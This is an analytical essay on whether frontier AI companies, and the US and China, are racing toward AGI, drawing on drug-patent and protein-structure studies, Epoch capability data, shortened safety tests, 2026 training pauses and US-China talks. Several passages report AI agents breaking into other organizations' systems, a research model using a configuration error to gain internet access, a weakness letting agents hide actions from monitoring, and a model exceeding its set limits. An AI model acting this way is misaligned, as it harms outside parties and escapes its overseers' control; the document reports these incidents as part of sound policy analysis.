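The most concrete result was a pair of matching pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI on access for outside evaluators. Amodei promised to give them desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If both companies kept their word, each could more easily tell whether the other was breaking its safety promises.

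It isn't clear that either has done so. In October the two companies were still seeking control over what the evaluators could publish. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that month, said Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A search found no confirmation of this, and no report that embedded evaluators had started work at OpenAI.

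### Who gains from a slowdown

Amodei's critics questioned his motives. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, so Altman's agreement is stronger evidence of a willingness to collaborate than Amodei's proposal. Musk's support is harder to interpret, because Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

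David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, argued that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. He told them to stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". But a company may sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first if it thinks slowing down is safe only when its rivals do the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia has its own commercial interest, since a slowdown would make buying its chips less urgent.

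Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of using fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. He also reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company made it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI. People can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still race to build it. The emails of OpenAI's founders show both, and Amodei argues openly that abandoning the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers.

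In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Companies list almost any conceivable risk in such documents, but they can face legal action for false statements, so the warning deserves more trust than an essay. It supports the race models' assumption that precautions slow a developer down, or at least shows that Anthropic considers this a serious possibility.

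Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He was judging a precaution by how far it set Anthropic back against its rivals.

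In the same essay, Amodei described how competition can improve safety. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He calls the strategy a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He adds that it could set a good example from second place.

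### Asking the researchers

A search found no survey that asked AGI researchers whether their own projects were racing. Leaders' statements and open letters are a poor substitute, since leaders speak for their companies and people who sign letters tend to have strong views.

A useful survey would contact a random sample of staff at each company and keep their answers anonymous. It should avoid just asking whether there is "a race", because one person might take this to mean competition for customers and another a contest for control of the world. Separate questions could cover how much the first company to build AGI would gain, how bad it would be if a particular rival got there first, and whether the respondent's team had shortened or dropped a safety check in the past year because of a competitor's plans. Asking researchers at the small academic projects the same questions would show whether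 they think about rivals at all.

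## What projects do when a rival is close

The employees who signed the 2026 open letter wrote that competition keeps their companies from slowing down, but the letter doesn't show what the companies would have done without a rival. Economists have studied the same problem in drug discovery and structural biology, where people also compete to be first.

### Whether drug companies chased each other

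Economics textbooks often illustrate a winner-take-all contest with two drug companies racing for a patent. In theory, each company must spend more whenever the other does, and together they can waste the whole value of the prize. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, checked whether real companies behave this way, using confidential figures from ten large drug companies on individual research programmes, covering more than 17 years.

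Cockburn (1999), in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, compares patent races to the Klondike gold rush, in which prospectors rushed to wherever gold was found and every nugget one of them dug up left fewer for the rest. If drug companies race in this way, their spending on a given type of drug should rise together, and one company's success should make its rivals less successful.

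The first prediction is hard to test because rivals' spending can rise together when a discovery makes the same research more promising for everyone. Cockburn and Henderson looked for such discoveries partly by tracking the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year. Rivals' spending was only weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared once they accounted for shared opportunities. Year-to-year changes in spending weren't correlated either. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending on that programme the year before.

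The second prediction failed more clearly. When a company's rivals produced 10% more important patents per research dollar than average, the company itself produced about 2% more. Cockburn and Henderson think companies were learning from each other's results. There was also more than one prize, since at least 12 similar ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, came into use.

As Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge, none of this rules out strategic behaviour. Cockburn gives the example of a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast rival and sensibly gives up. There would be no chase, although only one runner could win. In a model by Grossman and Shapiro, the leader in a patent race works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. An average over close and distant rivals could hide this effect, so a test for racing should focus on close rivals.

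Nobody outside the frontier developers has spending figures as detailed as Cockburn and Henderson's. The companies' total spending has risen together, but a shared cause, such as the success of ChatGPT, could explain that. On the second test, AI looks more like drug discovery than the Klondike, since DeepSeek built its own reasoning model within months of OpenAI's. However, companies could keep learning from each other until they reach AGI and still believe that only the first to reach it will be rewarded.

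### Rushed work on important proteins

Hill and Stein (2025) studied the quality of work rather than spending in *Race to the Bottom*. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database scores every structure on measures such as resolution, which researchers can't easily manipulate. It also records dates, so Hill and Stein could tell when two teams were working on the same protein at the same time.

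In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project does better work but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. Important projects attract the most competitors, so the model implies that scientists will rush them the most. To measure importance, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts available before the work began, such as how much had already been published about the protein.

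Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were four percentage points more likely to involve a race to publish than those at the 10th, an increase of 60%. Scientists finished the more important structures more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three-quarters of the others.

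Hill and Stein also checked whether quality was lower for important proteins because those proteins are harder to work on. They looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the poor quality, the link between importance and low quality should have been just as strong for these groups, but it was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how much competition researchers thought they faced. Those who expected a lot of competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

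This is strong evidence that competition can lead people to work faster and less carefully. It also makes the third part of the race claim less decisive, because these scientists weren't competing for an overwhelming prize. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations, and a 2023 version of the paper found that they were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. If people skip checks for a prize that small, a skipped check at an AI company wouldn't show that the company believes the first to reach AGI wins everything.

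Mistakes in protein research are also easier to repair than some mistakes in AI. Other teams usually repaired the damage by solving the same structure again, at an estimated $120,000 each time, and recovered most of the lost quality. AI developers can often correct a released model too, but not if the first mistake is the kind of disaster described in the race models.

### How close the frontier developers are

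Epoch AI's *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (Lee, 2026) measures how long each language model ranked first on the organization's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to June 2026, 17 models led. Half of them led for about seven weeks or less, and none led for 100 days.

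These figures overstate how often one company overtook another, because OpenAI often took the lead from its own earlier model. Its o1 replaced o1-mini, and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI appears to have led for the whole year from June 2025 except for 23 days in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

A company can lead for a year by a tiny margin, though. The table lists a 2026 model from each of five American companies and shows how long before each model's release the top score had reached the same level.

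| Company | Model | Score | Top score had reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 161.3 | Set the top score |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 161.0 | 7 weeks earlier |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 155.1 | 2 weeks earlier |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 April) | 154.6 | 17 weeks earlier |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (17 April) | 148.9 | At least 36 weeks earlier |

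OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level in June 2026. The difference between them was 0.3 points, too small to establish which was better when Epoch's margin of error for each model spans about 11 points or more. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of lead, and says that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant increases.

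The index is also an imperfect guide to who is ahead in building AGI, because it mostly covers models that outsiders can use, and a company's best system may still be in testing. But the companies watch each other's products too, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had good reason from those products to think the other was close. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that teams this closely matched will be the least cautious.

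### Two launches on one day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 155.9. One company may have hurried to spoil the other's launch, but the shared date and similar scores do not prove it.

However, same-day releases aren't very unlikely to happen by chance. Epoch's data include at least four OpenAI release dates and five Anthropic ones in the first half of 2026. If each company had picked its dates at random from the 129 weekdays in that period, the chance of at least one match would be about 15%. But all of these dates were Tuesdays or Thursdays, and choosing from only those 52 days raises the chance to about 34%. The two companies had also released models on the same day before, on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released an open-weight model.

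Shared hardware could bring release dates closer still. AI companies buy or rent chips from a few suppliers, who bring out new generations every year or two. Two companies that receive the same new chips in the spring and take about as long to train and test a model will finish at around the same time, even if neither is reacting to the other. Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific discoveries for the same reason. A study of AI releases would have to allow for chip deliveries before treating clustered dates as evidence that companies react to each other.

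The time between one company's releases is a little more informative. OpenAI took 98 days to follow GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, but only 28 to follow that with GPT-5.2. The faster release looks like a response to Google, which had taken the lead after GPT-5.1. But OpenAI also took 28 days to follow GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.4, when it was at least level with Anthropic, so it can release models this quickly even when no rival has pulled ahead.

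Even a company that deliberately launches on the same day as a rival may not have compromised safety, because it could have had a finished and tested model and chosen the day when announcing it would do the rival the most harm. To show that safety suffered, we would need to know what launch date the company had planned before it heard about its rival, and what it dropped to change that date.

### Shorter tests and late safety reports

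OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. People inside OpenAI told the Washington Post that staff had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, 2024). OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners.

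In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* cited eight people familiar with the company's testing, who said that staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate a model, down from several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but, in some cases, less than a week for o3. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

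These reports and Epoch's figures allow a rough comparison of OpenAI's testing when its rivals were distant and when they were close. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the longest, and rivals took almost a year to catch up with that model. It tested GPT-4o and o3 much more briefly, when other companies were close behind or ahead. We would expect this pattern if close rivals lead a company to take less care.

But three models are a small sample, and other things changed between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users and a large business to protect. Some tests that once needed people could run automatically, and a new model that resembles the last one may need less checking. OpenAI also couldn't have known while testing GPT-4 that no one would beat the model for a year. AI has no equivalent of Hill and Stein's structural-genomics groups, which did the same work with less interest in being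 first, so we can't tell how much testing would have shrunk without competition.

Safety reports have sometimes arrived late as well. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) quoted Google's explanation that the release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card the following month. When a report is late, people use the model before outsiders can check it. But a late report is weaker evidence than a shortened test that a company sacrificed safety, because the company may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up.

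The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause rests on the assumption that precautions put a company at a disadvantage, and it would apply equally whether the company feared losing customers or losing a race to AGI.

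### Pauses and cancelled releases

In the second half of 2026, several companies slowed down even though rivals were close. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems in July. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

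In the same period, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. A month before its publication, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into other organizations' systems during badly configured tests.

The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, slowed parts of their work at about the same time, but each did so after an accident of its own, without needing a promise from the other. The effect on their products is hard to see. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

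OpenAI's second pause went further. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause also covered internal use of these models.

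During those 11 days, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (30 September). Both companies had presumably finished most of the training earlier, so the launches don't show what their researchers were doing during the pause. But OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to stop, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to do.

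A pause can serve a company's own interests if it prevents a disaster that would harm the company. An AI developer whose agents break into other organizations can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, which would slow it down by more than 11 days. The Straits Times also reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI was therefore partly catching up on precautions it had lacked, whether or not haste was the reason.

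We can compare the length of each pause with the seven weeks that a model typically spends at the top of Epoch's index. The table includes Anthropic's decision, which Amodei discussed in November, to put off training its next model.

| What the company put off | Length | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training for release (August) | 14 days | 29% |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | 22% |
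| Anthropic: training of its next model (November) | At least 42 days | At least 86% |

The percentages are only a rough measure, since OpenAI ended many of those leads itself. But the two shorter pauses seem unlikely to lose a company its lead, even in a close contest, while a six-week pause could. That makes the November delay better evidence of restraint, though the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had not had urgent repairs to make.

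OpenAI also gave up a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI lost whatever revenue the model would have earned, and customers could try new models from Anthropic and Google instead. However, OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the model back, because a business customer is unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

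Meta's case was different because Meta was further behind, about four months behind the leaders. Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Unlike the losing participants in the *Falling Behind* experiment, Meta chose caution. Zuckerberg had a reason to cite the delay, though. He was suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, and Meta's voluntary delay supported his point.

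None of these pauses became a general halt. By December, OpenAI had been training again for two months, though both OpenAI and Anthropic may still have been withholding some of the models that had worried their staff.

### A contest for customers or for AGI

We would expect frequent releases, short tests and launches timed to hurt a competitor both from companies fighting over customers and from companies racing to AGI, so these behaviors are weak evidence for one over the other. The biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed their work for a few more citations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have far more at stake financially, even if AGI never arrives.

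What a company chooses to stop is more revealing. A company that cared mainly about customers would protect its releases and might put off research that won't make money for years. A company racing to AGI could give up a product more easily than its best models, especially once it uses those models to help build the next ones. It could cancel a release and keep using the model internally.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore poor evidence against a race to AGI, although it got plenty of attention. OpenAI's September pause is better evidence, despite lasting only 11 days, because it interrupted both the training of its most capable models and their use inside the company. Anthropic's November delay also affected training rather than sales, and lasted nearly four times as long. Both fit badly with the extreme version of the race claim, in which a company with a close rival gives up every precaution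 that slows it down, but they fit a milder version in which companies hurry until something goes wrong, stop until it is fixed, and then hurry again.

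## Whether American and Chinese projects race each other

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, but all three are American. When politicians speak of an AI race, they usually mean one between the United States and China. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a few companies and the other between the two countries.

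Governments mostly don't build frontier AI themselves, but they could still race by giving projects money and chips, or by relaxing safety rules, in the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. American and Chinese companies could also race each other even if both governments cared mainly about exports. So it helps to ask who made the decision behind each piece of evidence.

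| Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Joint papers | Researchers, if their employers and governments allow it |
| Moves between the countries | Researchers, within visa and travel rules |
| Export controls on chips | Governments |
| Release of model weights | Companies, unless a government forbids it |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Companies |
| Official talks | Governments |

### The Chinese projects of 2020

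Among the 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found five led from China and four more with a Chinese partner. The United States was involved in six of these nine, which suggested to them a relationship "more cooperative than competitive". There were three such partnerships in 2017, so they evidently made a mistake in calling the change "a decrease from 3". No other two countries shared as many projects as the United States and China; the United States shared four with Britain and four with Australia.

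However, the United States was also involved in most of the projects that had no Chinese involvement. It led or partnered in 35 of those 63 projects (56%), compared with six of the nine that involved China (67%). If it had been involved in five of the nine instead of six, that share would also have been 56%. The comparison is rough because most of the 35 were solely American projects, while any project involving both countries was international.

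A project that works in two countries isn't necessarily cooperating across the border, since a company may open a laboratory abroad to compete for local researchers. Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab, each part of a large Chinese technology company, were both present in a second country.

The survey also provides a little evidence about the Chinese state. Only two of the 72 projects were wholly within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both had begun working with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences since 2017, but the survey found no strategic military programme in any country.

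All of this is now history, not least because the broad American controls on chip exports began only in October 2022.

### Researchers who work across the border

The survey mostly left out joint papers, so it may have missed a good deal of cooperation between individuals. A paper by one researcher in Beijing and another in California shows that the two wanted to work together and that nobody stopped them, but it is weak evidence about either government's plans for AGI.

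Trends in joint papers are also easy to misread, as co-authorship networks are in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a conference's authors work in the United States and 20% in China. If authors paired up at random, 16% of two-author papers would have one author from each country. If China's share rose to 40% while the American share stayed the same, that figure would rise to 32%. The proportion of joint papers could therefore double without researchers becoming any keener to work with the other country.

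The movement of people between countries is better evidence about governments, because governments can obstruct it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the flow of talent between countries as evidence against a race, but they give no figures for it. There is also some evidence for a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report headlined "China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns". A government racing to AGI might well give this advice, but so might one worried about espionage or the arrest of its executives.

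The United States has restricted contact as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out in The Wire China that the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it. The international network of government AI safety institutes also left out Chinese institutions, although China had set up a counterpart in February 2025. Leaving them out makes it harder for safety researchers in the two countries to cooperate.

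### Who says that China is racing

American politicians of both parties talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing in May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

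In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the commission among the advocates of racing, along with Altman and Amodei, who have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify.

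These statements are mostly about what the United States should do or what might happen, and they contain little evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

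### Who denies it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, has made the fullest case that China isn't racing. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, he concluded that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He found no support for that story in China's public rhetoric or the available evidence on its investment.

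In The Wire China, he and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority. The government hoped that widespread use of AI would help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

Chinese planning documents support this reading. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, which are useful throughout an economy but have no end point to race toward. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only commits China to "explore development paths" for it.

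A secret programme wouldn't appear in any of these documents, but it would need an enormous amount of computing power. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to pool China's computing power. Such a move would be harder to hide than an intention, so this is probably better evidence than the documents.

The sources on this side overlap a good deal. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on him. But Transformer interviewed other specialists too, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who sees the AI+ Initiative as continuing the Communist Party's older, practical view of AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals.

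Chinese companies may have different goals from their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer notes that they invest far less than American companies, and that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Money raised is a less useful measure for Alibaba, which can pay for research out of its own revenue.

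Low spending is also weak evidence of low ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. They might behave quite differently if they had more of both. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they wouldn't try to achieve it by building ever-larger language models.

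### A race with one runner

A government that wrongly believed China was racing to build artificial general intelligence could drop its own precautions. This risk does not require an actual race, which, according to an objection quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, "needs at least two competitors trying to win".

The Trump administration has come close to this. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed Trump was right to revoke the order. He complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would restrict its own.

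Sacks was defending a decision that Trump had already made, and the administration had other reasons to want less regulation. Its officials also disagree about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. A government can give up precautions to gain market share without believing that AGI offers a decisive prize, though this rivalry has some of the same dangers as a race.

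### Why it matters whether China has started

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's advice to the United States depends on whether China is racing. They start with the payoffs as advocates of racing see them, then revise them twice. The table shows the payoffs for one country.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
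| After adding the risks of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing alone is worth less because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate. If AI advances through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could also stay close by stealing the leader's model, since AI companies can't yet keep determined states out. It could sabotage the leader's data centres too.

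In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if the country isn't sure what its rival will do, racing is still slightly better, because the country gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also have to claim that holding back can make a rival less likely to race.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would race if the United States did. The United States would then get 1.2 on average from racing (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1). If it held back, it would get 3 if China also held back and nothing otherwise, so restraint is better only if it lowers the chance that China races to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the payoffs beyond their order, so 60% isn't an estimate. But the example shows how strongly American restraint may have to influence China for the argument to hold.

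That influence is more plausible if China hasn't started racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nobody has, citing low government investment, the flow of talent and open-weight models. In their later article with Rendall, they add that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though they judge China only by its public statements and actions.

Their argument is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account, in which American companies race each other and use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

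### Chips, open models and copying

Export controls are the clearest evidence that the American government sees China as a competitor and wants to slow its AI progress. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because officials worried that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

Trump has been less consistent. His administration has licensed some sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2026, he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

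The same week, Trump's Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies using American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. He had reportedly put off tougher limits. Asked about divisions in his administration over China, Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

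A president who thought that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world probably wouldn't let diplomatic courtesy influence chip policy. Selling older chips while withholding the best ones makes more sense as an attempt to keep a commercial and military lead than as an attempt to reach AGI first. The export controls also make it harder to judge whether Chinese companies are racing, because we can't tell how much of their restraint is voluntary.

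Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, had set the global standard for open-weight models by 2025. Developers around the world were building on Chinese models, and the competition led American companies, including OpenAI, to change their policies on releasing models.

These releases are weak evidence about whether the companies are racing. They are better evidence about the government, which has championed open models when it could have told developers to keep them from Americans. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that China gains goodwill and influence from the releases. It could encourage openness now and end it later if it came to see AI as decisive, much as OpenAI's founders planned to share less as they got closer to AGI.

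American companies have also accused Chinese ones of copying their models. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite such accusations as a reason to think a leader can't easily stay far ahead. *The Great AI Game* predicts that the future of the race will depend on the contest between companies that protect their most advanced models and others that try to reproduce them more cheaply.

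Copying the leader's model shows that a company wants to catch up, as most companies that are behind do. It is weak evidence that the company plans to reach AGI first, because a company that only imitates the leader will struggle to overtake it.

Competing companies have responded to copying by working together in the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are all American. If OpenAI and Google used its information-sharing agreement to help each other stop DeepSeek from copying them, they would be collaborating with each other while competing with China.

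### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The American name therefore doesn't show that the governments plan to discuss machines far more capable than people.

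Before Trump and Xi met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American aims for the two countries: to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgment in control and share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences on AI. Sharing test methods would resemble what American companies already do through the Frontier Model Forum, and it would make sense even if the countries were racing.

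Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

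VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so the two countries could keep it and still race to build AGI. It is unclear whether officials held the formal session of the dialogue they had promised for November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

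Neither government has accepted a limit on the pace of its AI projects. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the new chip rule took effect on the day he met Xi. The incident channel could still provide useful evidence of collaboration if one country used it to report an accident that the other hadn't noticed, because that country would be admitting a weakness to its main rival for the sake of safety.
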